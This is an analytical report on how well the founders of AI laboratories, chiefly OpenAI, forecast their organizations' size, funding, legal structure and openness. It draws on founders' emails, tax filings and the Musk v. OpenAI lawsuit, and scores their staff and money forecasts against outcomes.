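# How well AI founders have forecast their own organizations

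## The organizations and what their founders said at the start

In 2016 OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory that had opened the previous December, applied to the US Internal Revenue Service for tax-exempt status as a charity. It wrote on the form that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to the Associated Press article *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (Associated Press, May 2026) reported that OpenAI, by then the seller of ChatGPT, was valued at $852 billion and was moving toward selling shares to the public. The technical plans on the 2016 form proved more accurate. OpenAI proposed to work on software that could "follow complex instructions in natural language", which is a fair description of what ChatGPT does.

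Founders of AI laboratories have made many such statements about their own organizations, mostly about how large the organization will grow, who will control it, how openly it will work, whether it will sell anything, and what it will refrain from building or releasing. Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, discussed all five subjects in 2015 while planning OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles their messages. Altman proposed to start with seven to ten people. A group of five, including himself and Musk, would govern and would keep discussing which work to open-source, or publish for anyone to use. A foundation would own the technology, and the researchers' financial upside would not depend on what they built. In November he added a planned bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone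 released technology that might endanger humanity.

### Five laboratories

DeepMind is the oldest of the five. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010. Early investors included Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Musk. The founders' stated aim was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with another of its research groups in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. The mission is now to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, presents this statement alongside very similar ones from DeepMind's rivals.

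OpenAI began partly as a response to Google. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The launch post by OpenAI (2015), dated December 11, named Altman and Musk as co-chairs, the machine learning researcher Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, as chief technology officer. The funders, who included Altman, Musk, Brockman, Thiel, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business, had together committed $1 billion. The purpose was to advance AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of the papers for a share listing in June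 2026 and said it had made no final decision on timing. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, expects the listing in 2027.

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in early 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million, that May. Willison (2026) found that the company's earliest certificate on file in Delaware gave its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its initial public offering in November 2026 was the biggest ever, according to Parekh.

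Musk launched xAI in 2023 as a competitor to OpenAI, which he had helped found and whose board he had left five years earlier. He said its purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe. By that December, xAI had raised about $135 million from investors it did not name, according to a securities filing. It merged with SpaceX in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. SpaceX had gone public in June. In October, after President Trump called for a switch to the term "Super Intelligence", Musk said the company would be renamed SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026) in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

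Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the youngest of these organizations and has changed the least. Sutskever left OpenAI and started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. SSI's website says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and a business model that insulates the work from short-term commercial pressure. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that SSI raised its first $1 billion in September 2024 from Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global, SV Angel and others. Gross left in 2025. By July 2026 SSI had no revenue, 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn, and the chipmaker Nvidia had just taken a stake. SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months, as Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's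 SSI to 10x its compute*. A month later, Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) that a first product might be close.

The five sets of statements are far from independent, because the organizations share founders and backers. Musk invested in DeepMind, co-founded OpenAI and then started xAI. Thiel backed DeepMind and OpenAI, Tallinn backed DeepMind and Anthropic, and former OpenAI staff co-founded both Anthropic and SSI. Someone founding a laboratory in 2021 or 2024 had already seen OpenAI's first plan run into the cost of computing power, so a better forecast from them may owe more to what they learned from OpenAI than to foresight.

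### Legal forms

An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders, who elect its directors. Alphabet, which owns Google and Google DeepMind, is one. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a different structure, and between them they have used four alternatives.

The US government exempts a nonprofit from income tax on two main conditions: its activities must advance its charitable purpose, and insiders may not use it for their private benefit. It can pay salaries and own a business that makes a profit. But it has no shareholders and cannot raise money by selling shares, which becomes a problem once its work needs more money than donors will give.

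OpenAI reached that point in 2019. In the post *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) said it had decided to grow much faster than it had first planned and would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years. It therefore created what it called a capped-profit company, a for-profit business with limited returns for investors, controlled by the nonprofit's board. The limit for the first round was 100 times the investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. Unless the company became enormously valuable, the first investors stood to gain about as much as ordinary shareholders would. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, and it has since dropped the capped-profit structure and become a public benefit corporation.

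A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must consider shareholders' financial interests alongside the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a specific public purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the difference with Musk's purchase of Twitter in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). He said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, they would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing an offer so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have had grounds to consider more than the price. However, directors largely decide how much weight to give the public purpose, and experience with this type of company is limited.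 Few are publicly traded, and those that are, including the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

Directors also tend to listen to whoever can remove them, so Anthropic's founders tried to change who held that power. They created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that gives it no right to profits but lets it elect and remove certain directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described five trustees who would choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. The aim, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), was to commit the company to safety and responsibility while allowing profits for investors.

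Founders have used these legal forms to predict how their organizations would behave. In its 2015 launch post, OpenAI argued that having no investors to repay would let it "better focus on a positive human impact", and SSI makes a similar inference from its business model. Lévesque thinks this inference is bad. She compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three settle conflicts between mission and money in favor of money, whatever their legal form, because training and running AI systems costs so much that they keep needing investors. AI Now is a persistent critic of the industry, and that is a strong conclusion to draw about three companies whose arrangements are still new. But she does identify a gap in OpenAI's reasoning, which left out that a nonprofit without shareholders still needs money, and that people who can provide very large sums usually want something in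 return.

### Where the statements come from

In this report, a founding-era statement is anything a founder or early funder said about the organization's future in roughly its first four years. Nearly all of these statements had a purpose besides forecasting accurately, and that purpose varies with the kind of document.

Launch posts are recruiting material. Three days before OpenAI's appeared, Musk wrote to Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Musk proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment because he thought $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He added that the commitment was real and that he would cover whatever others did not. The Associated Press puts what he gave in OpenAI's first years at $38 million. The drafts he and Altman exchanged that week also warned candidates that "the pay is low compared to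 what others will offer", which the published post replaced with "the work is difficult". That change may only have kept the post accurate, because on the morning of the launch Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers and asked Musk to agree to raises of $100,000 to $200,000 a year for everyone.

Posts on a company's own website can also change later. In two copies from December 2015, in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), OpenAI wants AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's site in 2026, the sentence ends "as possible". It is unclear who removed "safely", when, or whether they meant anything by it. The word qualifies what OpenAI promised about openness, so the copies made at the time are better evidence of that promise.

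Charters and certificates of incorporation carry more weight. In 2019, OpenAI required its investors and employees to sign agreements that its duty to its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, came before their returns. But these documents are broadly worded. In the later certificates that Willison read, Anthropic replaced its original purpose with "the long term benefit of humanity", and it is hard to think of a business decision that either wording would clearly forbid.

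A tax application is more specific, and the applicant signs it under penalty of perjury. But the applicant also wants an exemption, and so has reason to stress charitable plans and leave commercial ones vague. The Associated Press consulted Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer for nonprofits, who found OpenAI's 2016 application typical. He saw nothing improper in a structure that "may have developed later", provided OpenAI reported the changes on its annual returns. OpenAI has done so. The Associated Press disclosed in the same article that it has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI.

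The private emails come closest to showing what the founders thought, but they also need the most careful reading. They became public because Musk sued OpenAI, and the parties to the lawsuit chose what to show. Musk wanted to prove that his co-founders had betrayed a shared plan for a nonprofit. OpenAI, which published further messages on its blog in March and December 2024, wanted to prove that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk knew this. Some names and passages are blacked out. Other exchanges left little trace. For example, Brockman's November 2015 message about the draft launch post follows up on a phone call that the compilation does not record. The writers were also not always candid with each other. In 2015 Altman was courting Musk as a donor and had reason to describe the project in terms Musk would like. The emails' advantage is that they were written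 at the time, so nobody could adjust a 2015 forecast to fit what happened in 2023.

Share prospectuses come much later. Anthropic was more than five years old when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so the document is better evidence of how things turned out than of what anyone expected. A prospectus is more reliable than a blog post on numbers and voting rights, because securities law punishes false statements to investors. But the regulator does not vouch for it, as the cover page must state, and companies also write prospectuses to sell shares and to protect themselves against lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), who follows the company in detail, finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. Statements of principle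 in a prospectus may also have no legal force, as was the case with the motto "Don't Be Evil" in Google's 2004 prospectus.

These sources cover the five laboratories unevenly. OpenAI was a charity with public tax filings, it published a great deal about itself, and its founders' private correspondence later came out in a lawsuit. Willison points out that Anthropic never had to make such filings. The certificates he read were public only because a researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, had obtained them from the State of Delaware and shared them. DeepMind was a private British company for its first years, and SSI still discloses very little. A count of failed forecasts would therefore rank OpenAI last even if all five sets of founders had been wrong equally often.

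## Forecasts, intentions, promises and pitches

To count failed forecasts, one must first decide which statements were forecasts. A founder of OpenAI who told a donor in 2017 that it would stay a nonprofit could have been predicting, describing a plan, making a promise, or trying to keep the donor giving. OpenAI's creation of a for-profit company in 2019 would make the prediction wrong, the plan out of date, or the promise broken, which are very different faults. Musk and OpenAI fought in court for two years over which kind of statement its founders had made to him.

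### What makes each kind fail

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and it fails if that does not happen, however sincere the forecaster was or how hard they tried. In June 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI would "solve the 1v1 version of the game in 1 month", meaning that its software would master one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. The software beat the world's best players on August 11, about a month late, according to OpenAI (2024), whose post *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* reproduces the messages. In July Sutskever forecast that by the end of August OpenAI would "completely solve the problem of adversarial examples", which are inputs altered slightly to fool an AI system. Researchers were still struggling with them years later.

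An intention is what a speaker plans to do, and the speaker may change it without wronging anyone. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), compared "I am going to be sick" with "I am going to take a walk". The grammar is the same, but people usually support the first with evidence, such as nausea, and the second with a reason for walking. She also imagined a man buying groceries from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list does not match the groceries, the detective should correct the list. If the shopper's own list says butter and he comes home with margarine, he bought the wrong thing, and crossing out "butter" would not fix that. A forecast is like the detective's list, and an intention is like the shopper's.

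Founders mostly talk about their own organizations, which makes forecasts and intentions easy to confuse. Anscombe's distinction helps here: people support a forecast with evidence that it will come true, and an intention with reasons for acting. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI would achieve a "conventionally significant result" within six to nine months "simply because the people we already have are very good". He would direct the work himself, but this was a forecast because he gave evidence that the work would succeed. Altman's 2015 proposal to start with seven to ten people was an intention. If he had then decided to hire 20, that would have been a change of plan rather than a forecasting error.

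A stated intention can still be insincere or unrealistic. Listeners also treat plans as evidence of what will happen. A researcher who read in 2015 that OpenAI would have no investors to repay would reasonably have expected to work for an organization without investors. It is therefore fair to compare founders' plans with what happened, though a plan that proved inaccurate was not necessarily dishonest.

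A commitment is a promise, so the person it is made to is entitled to have it kept. That person can release the speaker from it, but the speaker cannot simply change their mind, even for a good reason. OpenAI's founders knew how a promise differs from an intention. On the day of the launch, Musk asked whether Sutskever had "come back with a solid yes", and Altman answered, "yes committed committed. just gave his word." The day after, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each and asked them for "a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers", as Brockman recalled in a message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

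Promises also raise a problem about evidence. Most people who try to quit smoking fail, so someone who promises to quit seems either to be ignoring the evidence or to be making a promise they do not expect to keep. The philosopher Berislav Marușić defended such promises in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). He argued that when it is up to you whether you do something, you can settle what you will do by asking whether you have good enough reason to do it, and need not predict your own conduct as an observer would. One objection is that this licenses wishful thinking, and that a person relying on the promise would still want to know how often such promises fail.

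Even if Marušić is right, his argument covers only what is up to the person promising. In July 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and called funding "the biggest piece that's outside of our direct control". OpenAI's founders could have promised never to set up a for-profit company, since they could always have kept it by doing less. But they were in no position to promise that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and also keep up with Google, because that depended on how much donors gave.

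A pitch is a statement made to win staff, money or public goodwill. It is defined by its purpose, so it can also be a forecast, an intention or a commitment. For example, Musk's offer to cover whatever other donors did not was a commitment to his co-founders, while the $1 billion in the launch post was also a pitch to recruits. A pitch fails if the speaker does not believe it or leaves out something the listener would obviously want to know, but not just because it was meant to persuade.

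### Musk's forecast of 0%

On December 26, 2018, ten months after leaving OpenAI's board, Musk wrote to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was 0% "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". He added, "Not 1%." Four years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it has been one of Google's main competitors in AI ever since.

If this counts as a failed forecast, it gets the worst possible score on two common measures of error. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Musk's score would be (0 − 1)² = 1, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The logarithmic penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened. Musk's probability was zero, so his penalty would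 be infinite.

"Not 1%" made his forecast only slightly worse by the Brier score, but infinitely worse by the logarithmic penalty. A forecast of 1% would have had a Brier score of 0.98, where 0% scored 1. Its logarithmic penalty would have been about 4.6, which is bad, but better forecasts later could have brought his average down. The penalty for 0% is infinite, so no later forecasts can lower the average. It is so harsh because a forecaster who says 0% should be willing to bet everything they have against the event.

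However, Musk's forecast applied only if OpenAI did not change dramatically, and OpenAI did change dramatically. It received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025). In July 2019, seven months after Musk's email, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, more than seven times as much, and it added $2 billion in March 2021. OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the for-profit company it had created in March 2019, according to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw.

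The forecast is therefore void and counts neither for nor against Musk, because nobody can observe how OpenAI would have done on donations alone.

Another forecast in Musk's email is harder to excuse. He wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Microsoft's two investments before ChatGPT came to $3 billion over almost four years, or less than $1 billion a year. Unless other investors put in much more than Microsoft did, OpenAI became relevant with considerably less money than Musk thought it needed, and received it more slowly. He was right that OpenAI would need far more than donors were giving.

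Forecasters can also use conditions to avoid ever being wrong, by always adding "unless something dramatic changes". In this case the change was large enough to count as dramatic by almost any definition. Musk also had reason to think that change was possible. Altman had sent him draft terms for a for-profit company that August, and nine days before the email had told him about a pending deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft. If Musk had written that no such change would come, his forecast would have been unconditional and wrong. But he didn't say how likely such a change was.

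In its 2024 post, OpenAI left out the condition and wrote in summary that Musk "walked away and told us we would fail". According to the post's timeline, Musk also said in January 2018 that OpenAI was bound to fail unless it merged into Tesla. In the email reproduced under that entry, Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", but he named two ways to avoid it, one of which was a major expansion of OpenAI itself.

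### A way of scoring the statements

To avoid this kind of mistake, it is best to write down a statement's exact wording, date, audience, any conditions and what would count as success before looking at how it turned out. The wording should come from a copy made at the time. Even then, sources can disagree on details such as the date. OpenAI's post gives one of Altman's replies to Musk the same date and time as the message he was answering, while Gonzalez Rogers dated the reply to the next day. A day makes no difference there, but a few months can matter a great deal. Forecasting that OpenAI would raise billions was much easier in late 2019 than a few months earlier, before Microsoft's first investment.

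Deciding what counts as success is the hardest part, and numbers do not always help. In February 2016 Musk wrote that the probability of "DeepMind creating a deep mind" might not get past 50% in two to three years but would likely move past 10%. The forecast has percentages and a deadline, but nobody can score it, because he did not define "a deep mind" and there is no record of true probabilities to check it against.

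The term "nonprofit" has the same problem, though it seems much clearer. After the trial in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said that "OpenAI is a not-for-profit, mission-driven organization", according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. The original nonprofit still exists, alongside a public benefit corporation in which it owns a stake. Whether a forecast that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit came true therefore depends on whether the nonprofit only has to survive or must also own the technology. Altman's 2015 plan was for a foundation to own the technology, so ownership is the better test for statements from that period.

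That example also suggests how to deal with hindsight. Anyone scoring OpenAI's founders in 2026 already knows what happened and could choose a test that makes the founders look good or bad. Scorers have less room to do this if they take the test from what the speaker wrote at the time, or if they use the same test for every laboratory.

People say different things in public and in private, so founders' public and private forecasts need separate scores. Private forecasts are better evidence of what founders believed, but public statements persuaded researchers to join and donors to give. If the two were averaged, a founder who was accurate in private and misleading in public would look fairly reliable, even though people had relied on the misleading statements.

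A Brier score requires a probability, and founders rarely gave one, so the best available measure for most of their forecasts is how far off they were in size or time. For an intention, it is useful to record whether the speaker really had it and why they dropped it, and for a commitment, who received it and whether that person ever released the speaker from it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

In October 2022 Musk complained to Altman that what had become of OpenAI was a "bait and switch", an accusation about how it had been pitched. Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad". He reminded Musk that OpenAI had offered him equity, and wrote that he and his colleagues had seen "no alternative to a structure change given the amount of capital we needed". He did not say whether anyone had promised Musk anything.

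Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, dropped the case in June, and sued again in federal court in August. He said the roughly $38 million he gave came with the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. Altman and OpenAI replied that there was never a promise to keep it a nonprofit forever, the Associated Press reported.

Musk first claimed that there was a contract, which he called a founding agreement. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claim that the contract was express but let him argue that it was implied. He dropped that argument in October 2025. That left his claims of fraud, unjust enrichment, and breach of a charitable trust. A charitable trust can arise when someone gives money for a specific charitable purpose, which the recipient then has to respect. OpenAI's lawyers said Musk had given his money for general purposes. They pointed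 out that OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted donations, and that Musk had access to them and never objected.

The fraud claim was based on a few sentences from September 2017. Talks about turning OpenAI into a for-profit company had broken down, and Musk wrote that he would stop funding it until the others "made a firm commitment to stay". Altman answered, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent word through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, that he would like to continue with the non-profit structure. In its 2025 motion to end the case before trial, OpenAI called these remarks "at best, expressions of present feeling". OpenAI also cited rulings that promises too vague to enforce, and predictions about future events and goals, generally cannot be fraud. Gonzalez Rogers had called it a "toss-up" whether Musk had identified any legally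 binding promises.

Taken literally, Altman's 2017 reply about the nonprofit expressed an attitude, or at most an intention. But Musk had asked for a commitment, and Altman could expect him to take an enthusiastic answer as a yes. Still, Altman didn't give his word. In 2015, when Musk asked whether Sutskever was certain to join, Altman had told him that Sutskever had given his. The 2017 reply is best classed as an intention that also served as a pitch, since Musk was threatening to withdraw his money.

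On January 15, 2026, Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case. She explained that under California law, a person who promises to do something implies that they intend to do it. If they have no such intention when they make the promise, they have misrepresented a fact about their state of mind, and that can be fraud whatever happens afterward.

Brockman's private notes gave Gonzalez Rogers a reason to think a jury might find such a lie. He wrote in November 2017 that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". By "b-corp" he meant a for-profit company with a public purpose. He also wrote that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Gonzalez Rogers said one could read the notes as showing an intent to deceive, but she did not decide whether Brockman had deceived anyone.

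Marușić's argument defends people who sincerely mean to keep a promise but doubt that they will manage it, so it would not cover Brockman. He wrote that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", so his doubt was about whether he wanted to keep the nonprofit structure. But these were notes to himself during a bitter negotiation, and people change their minds in such notes. OpenAI did not create its for-profit company for another 16 months. Brockman also avoided the word he had told himself not to use. In January 2018 he wrote to Musk that OpenAI must "try our best to remain a non-profit", and it is very hard to prove that someone broke a promise to try.

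Musk's own conduct weakened his case. He had stopped his quarterly payments of $5 million before the September assurances, and he testified that by 2017 he suspected OpenAI's leaders were swindling him. That suspicion makes it harder to argue that he relied on the assurances, although he kept paying the rent on OpenAI's offices until September 2020. He was not firmly attached to the nonprofit structure either. According to a message from Brockman to Zilis, Musk said in July 2017 that it had been right early on but "may not be the right one now", which suggests he was reconsidering the plan rather than holding others to a promise.

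However, Musk's willingness to change the structure with himself involved did not necessarily free the others to change it without him. Brockman seems to have seen this, writing in his notes that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". When Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, learned of OpenAI's commercial plans in early 2018, he wondered in a message whether its big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that its staff could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". His message is good evidence of what donors could have expected, but it does not show what they were promised.

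The trial opened in Oakland at the end of April 2026. Musk had two claims left against OpenAI, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and was seeking $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Good Morning America (2026). He wanted the money to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman to be removed from the board.

On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Their verdict was advisory, leaving the decision to Gonzalez Rogers, who agreed and dismissed the claims as untimely, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit and did not rule on Musk's allegations, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls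 verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) noted. No court has decided whether OpenAI's founders made Musk a promise or broke one.

Both sides have claimed more than that. Savitt said the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". In a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and that the "only question is WHEN they did it".

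The jurors evidently did not accept Musk's argument that OpenAI had kept him from discovering the full extent of the change until 2023. He complained, for instance, that Altman told him in March 2019 that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit", but four months later Microsoft received rights to as much as $20 billion in profits. In January, Gonzalez Rogers had thought the evidence on timing mixed enough to need a trial. The time limit for suing was three years and Musk sued in August 2024, so the jurors must have thought that he knew enough, or should have known enough, by August 2021.

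Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal might be hard to win, and said that a substantial amount of evidence supported the verdict. The appeal would be decided on the time limit, so even if the court reversed her dismissal, the result would probably be another trial rather than a ruling on what the founders had promised.

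## Size: people, money and computing power

Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI's early hiring and spending plans public, so anyone can compare them with its tax returns. The table below divides each outcome by its forecast. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was right, 0.5 means the outcome was half the forecast, and 2 means it was twice the forecast. "Est." marks estimates, which the text explains.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
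|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Altman | 7 to 10 people to start | About 8, December 2015 | About 1 |
| Late 2015 | Altman and Brockman, in private | $100 million raised | $133 million in donations by end of 2020 | 1.3 |
| December 2015 | OpenAI, in public | $1 billion committed | The same $133 million | 0.13 |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | 80 staff in January 2018 | 65 (est.) | 0.8 |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | 120 staff in January 2019 | About 100 | 0.8 |
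| July 2017 | Sutskever | 200 staff in January 2020 | 130 (est.) | 0.7 |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | At most $18 million on computing in the next year | $31 million in 2018 (est.) | 1.7 |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | AGI with under $10 billion of hardware | Unresolved | None |
| January 2018 | Brockman | 100 staff at end of 2018 | About 100 | 1.0 |
| January 2018 | Brockman | 300 staff at end of 2019 | 130 (est.) | 0.4 |
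| January 2018 | Brockman | 900 staff at end of 2020 | 190 (est.) | 0.2 |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic | $10.9 billion revenue in second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion (est.) | 1.1 |

### Staff

Altman planned to start with seven to ten people, and on launch day Musk sent a welcome email to eight, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. This number was easy to get right because the founders decided how many people to hire.

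The later plans covered longer periods. In July 2017 OpenAI had 55 staff, and Sutskever wrote that it needed 80 by January 2018, 120 by January 2019 and 200 by January 2020. Six months later Brockman wrote to Musk that he would like to have 100 at the end of 2018, 300 at the end of 2019 and 900 at the end of 2020. This raised the target for the start of 2020 from 200 to 300.

Brockman's first number was almost exactly right. In March 2019, OpenAI said it had around 100 staff. It reported 113 employees on its 2018 tax return, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, but that figure covers everyone employed at any time in the year, including people who had left. By either count, Sutskever's 120 was a little high.

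The nonprofit's tax returns don't show OpenAI's full size after 2018, because OpenAI moved its employees to the new for-profit company. The nonprofit spent $12.2 million on ordinary salaries in 2018 and $364,000 in 2020, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. In 2019 it paid Sutskever $29,167, while a related organization paid him $234,274. It reported 11 employees on its 2020 return, a count that leaves out the for-profit's staff.

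The next overall count, 375 in January 2023, comes from a weaker source, Longterm Wiki's *openai foundation*. If OpenAI grew by a constant percentage each month between March 2019 and January 2023, it had about 130 people at the start of 2020 and about 190 at the end of that year. The same method, applied to the 20 months after July 2017, gives the estimate of 65 for January 2018. Real growth was surely less steady than this method assumes.

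But even without the estimates, we can tell that Brockman's forecast of 900 people was too high. If OpenAI had reached 900 in 2020, it would have had to lose more than half of them over the next two years, while it was building ChatGPT. It is less certain that his forecast of 300 was too high, but to reach it OpenAI would have had to triple its staff in nine months and then add only 75 people in three years.

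Brockman wrongly expected OpenAI's growth to speed up suddenly. Its staff grew from about 40 people at the beginning of 2017 to about 100 in March 2019, multiplying by roughly 1.5 each year, but he planned to triple it every year from the end of 2018. If he had started from his own figure of 100 and assumed the existing pace would continue, he would have forecast about 150 people after one year and 230 after two, much closer to the estimates than 300 and 900.

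In his defense, these were plans, and he wrote that OpenAI was ready to scale massively "given the resources", which it did not have in 2018. But lack of money can explain only part of the error, because Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July 2019, almost a year and a half before his last deadline, and OpenAI evidently did not use it to hire hundreds of people a year.

In a June 2017 email, Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, which was a reason to buy computing power. A month later he wrote that OpenAI was "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas", which suggested hiring instead. OpenAI's later spending fit the first claim better. In 2018 it spent $15.4 million on pay and benefits and $36.1 million on everything else, according to Civic Intelligence.

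The founders also underestimated what people would cost. In February 2016 Brockman planned to keep salaries mostly flat and to offer Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher at Google, the founding team's terms of $275,000 and a small stake in Y Combinator's startups. Musk replied, "Let's go higher." According to ProPublica, OpenAI paid Goodfellow $808,243 that year and Sutskever $1.9 million. Brockman received $175,000.

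### The $1 billion pledge

Brockman and Altman first planned to raise $100 million, according to the March post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024). At Musk's urging, they announced $1 billion instead, "to avoid sounding hopeless". By OpenAI's account, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

The tax returns support that total. ProPublica lists contributions of $13.8 million in 2016, $33.2 million in 2017, $49.9 million in 2018, $33.6 million in 2019 and $2.7 million in 2020, which add up to $133.2 million. Another $5 million arrived between 2021 and 2024. OpenAI therefore received about 14% of the announced amount.

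The private plan was far more accurate than the public one. Brockman and Altman had $100 million in mind but announced ten times as much. OpenAI had received $97 million by the end of 2018, three years after the launch, so the two seem to have had a good idea of what donors would give a new AI laboratory.

Counting non-cash gifts would not change the result much. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI computing with a list price of $60 million for $10 million, and soon softened the terms after Musk objected to promoting Microsoft's products. Even if OpenAI had used all of it and the whole $50 million discount counted as a donation, the total would be less than a fifth of $1 billion. OpenAI probably used much less, since Altman wrote in late 2018 that he was working on moving its computing from Google to Microsoft.

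Reports from the trial put Musk's donations at $38 million, which is consistent with OpenAI's "less than $45M". He paid in installments. SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) wrongly describes the $38 million as a donation made at the time of the 2015 launch. OpenAI received only $13.8 million from all donors in 2016, and its accounts show that it carried nothing over from 2015. Musk's total is 29% of what donors gave through 2020, and a much larger share of what they gave in the first two years.

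OpenAI described the $1 billion as "committed" and said in its launch post that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years, so it would be unfair to treat the announcement as a forecast that it would soon have the full sum in the bank. The spending forecast was accurate, as OpenAI spent $91 million from 2016 through 2018, or 9% of the sum announced. The commitment could have been real even if OpenAI had not yet needed the rest of the money.

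By 2017, though, less than two years after its launch, OpenAI did need more money, and its founders did not act as if they could draw on the more than $850 million that funders had supposedly already committed. After the talks about a for-profit company broke down that September, Zilis summarized the founders' views for Musk. Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions in donations "if there is a definitive effort". Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions.

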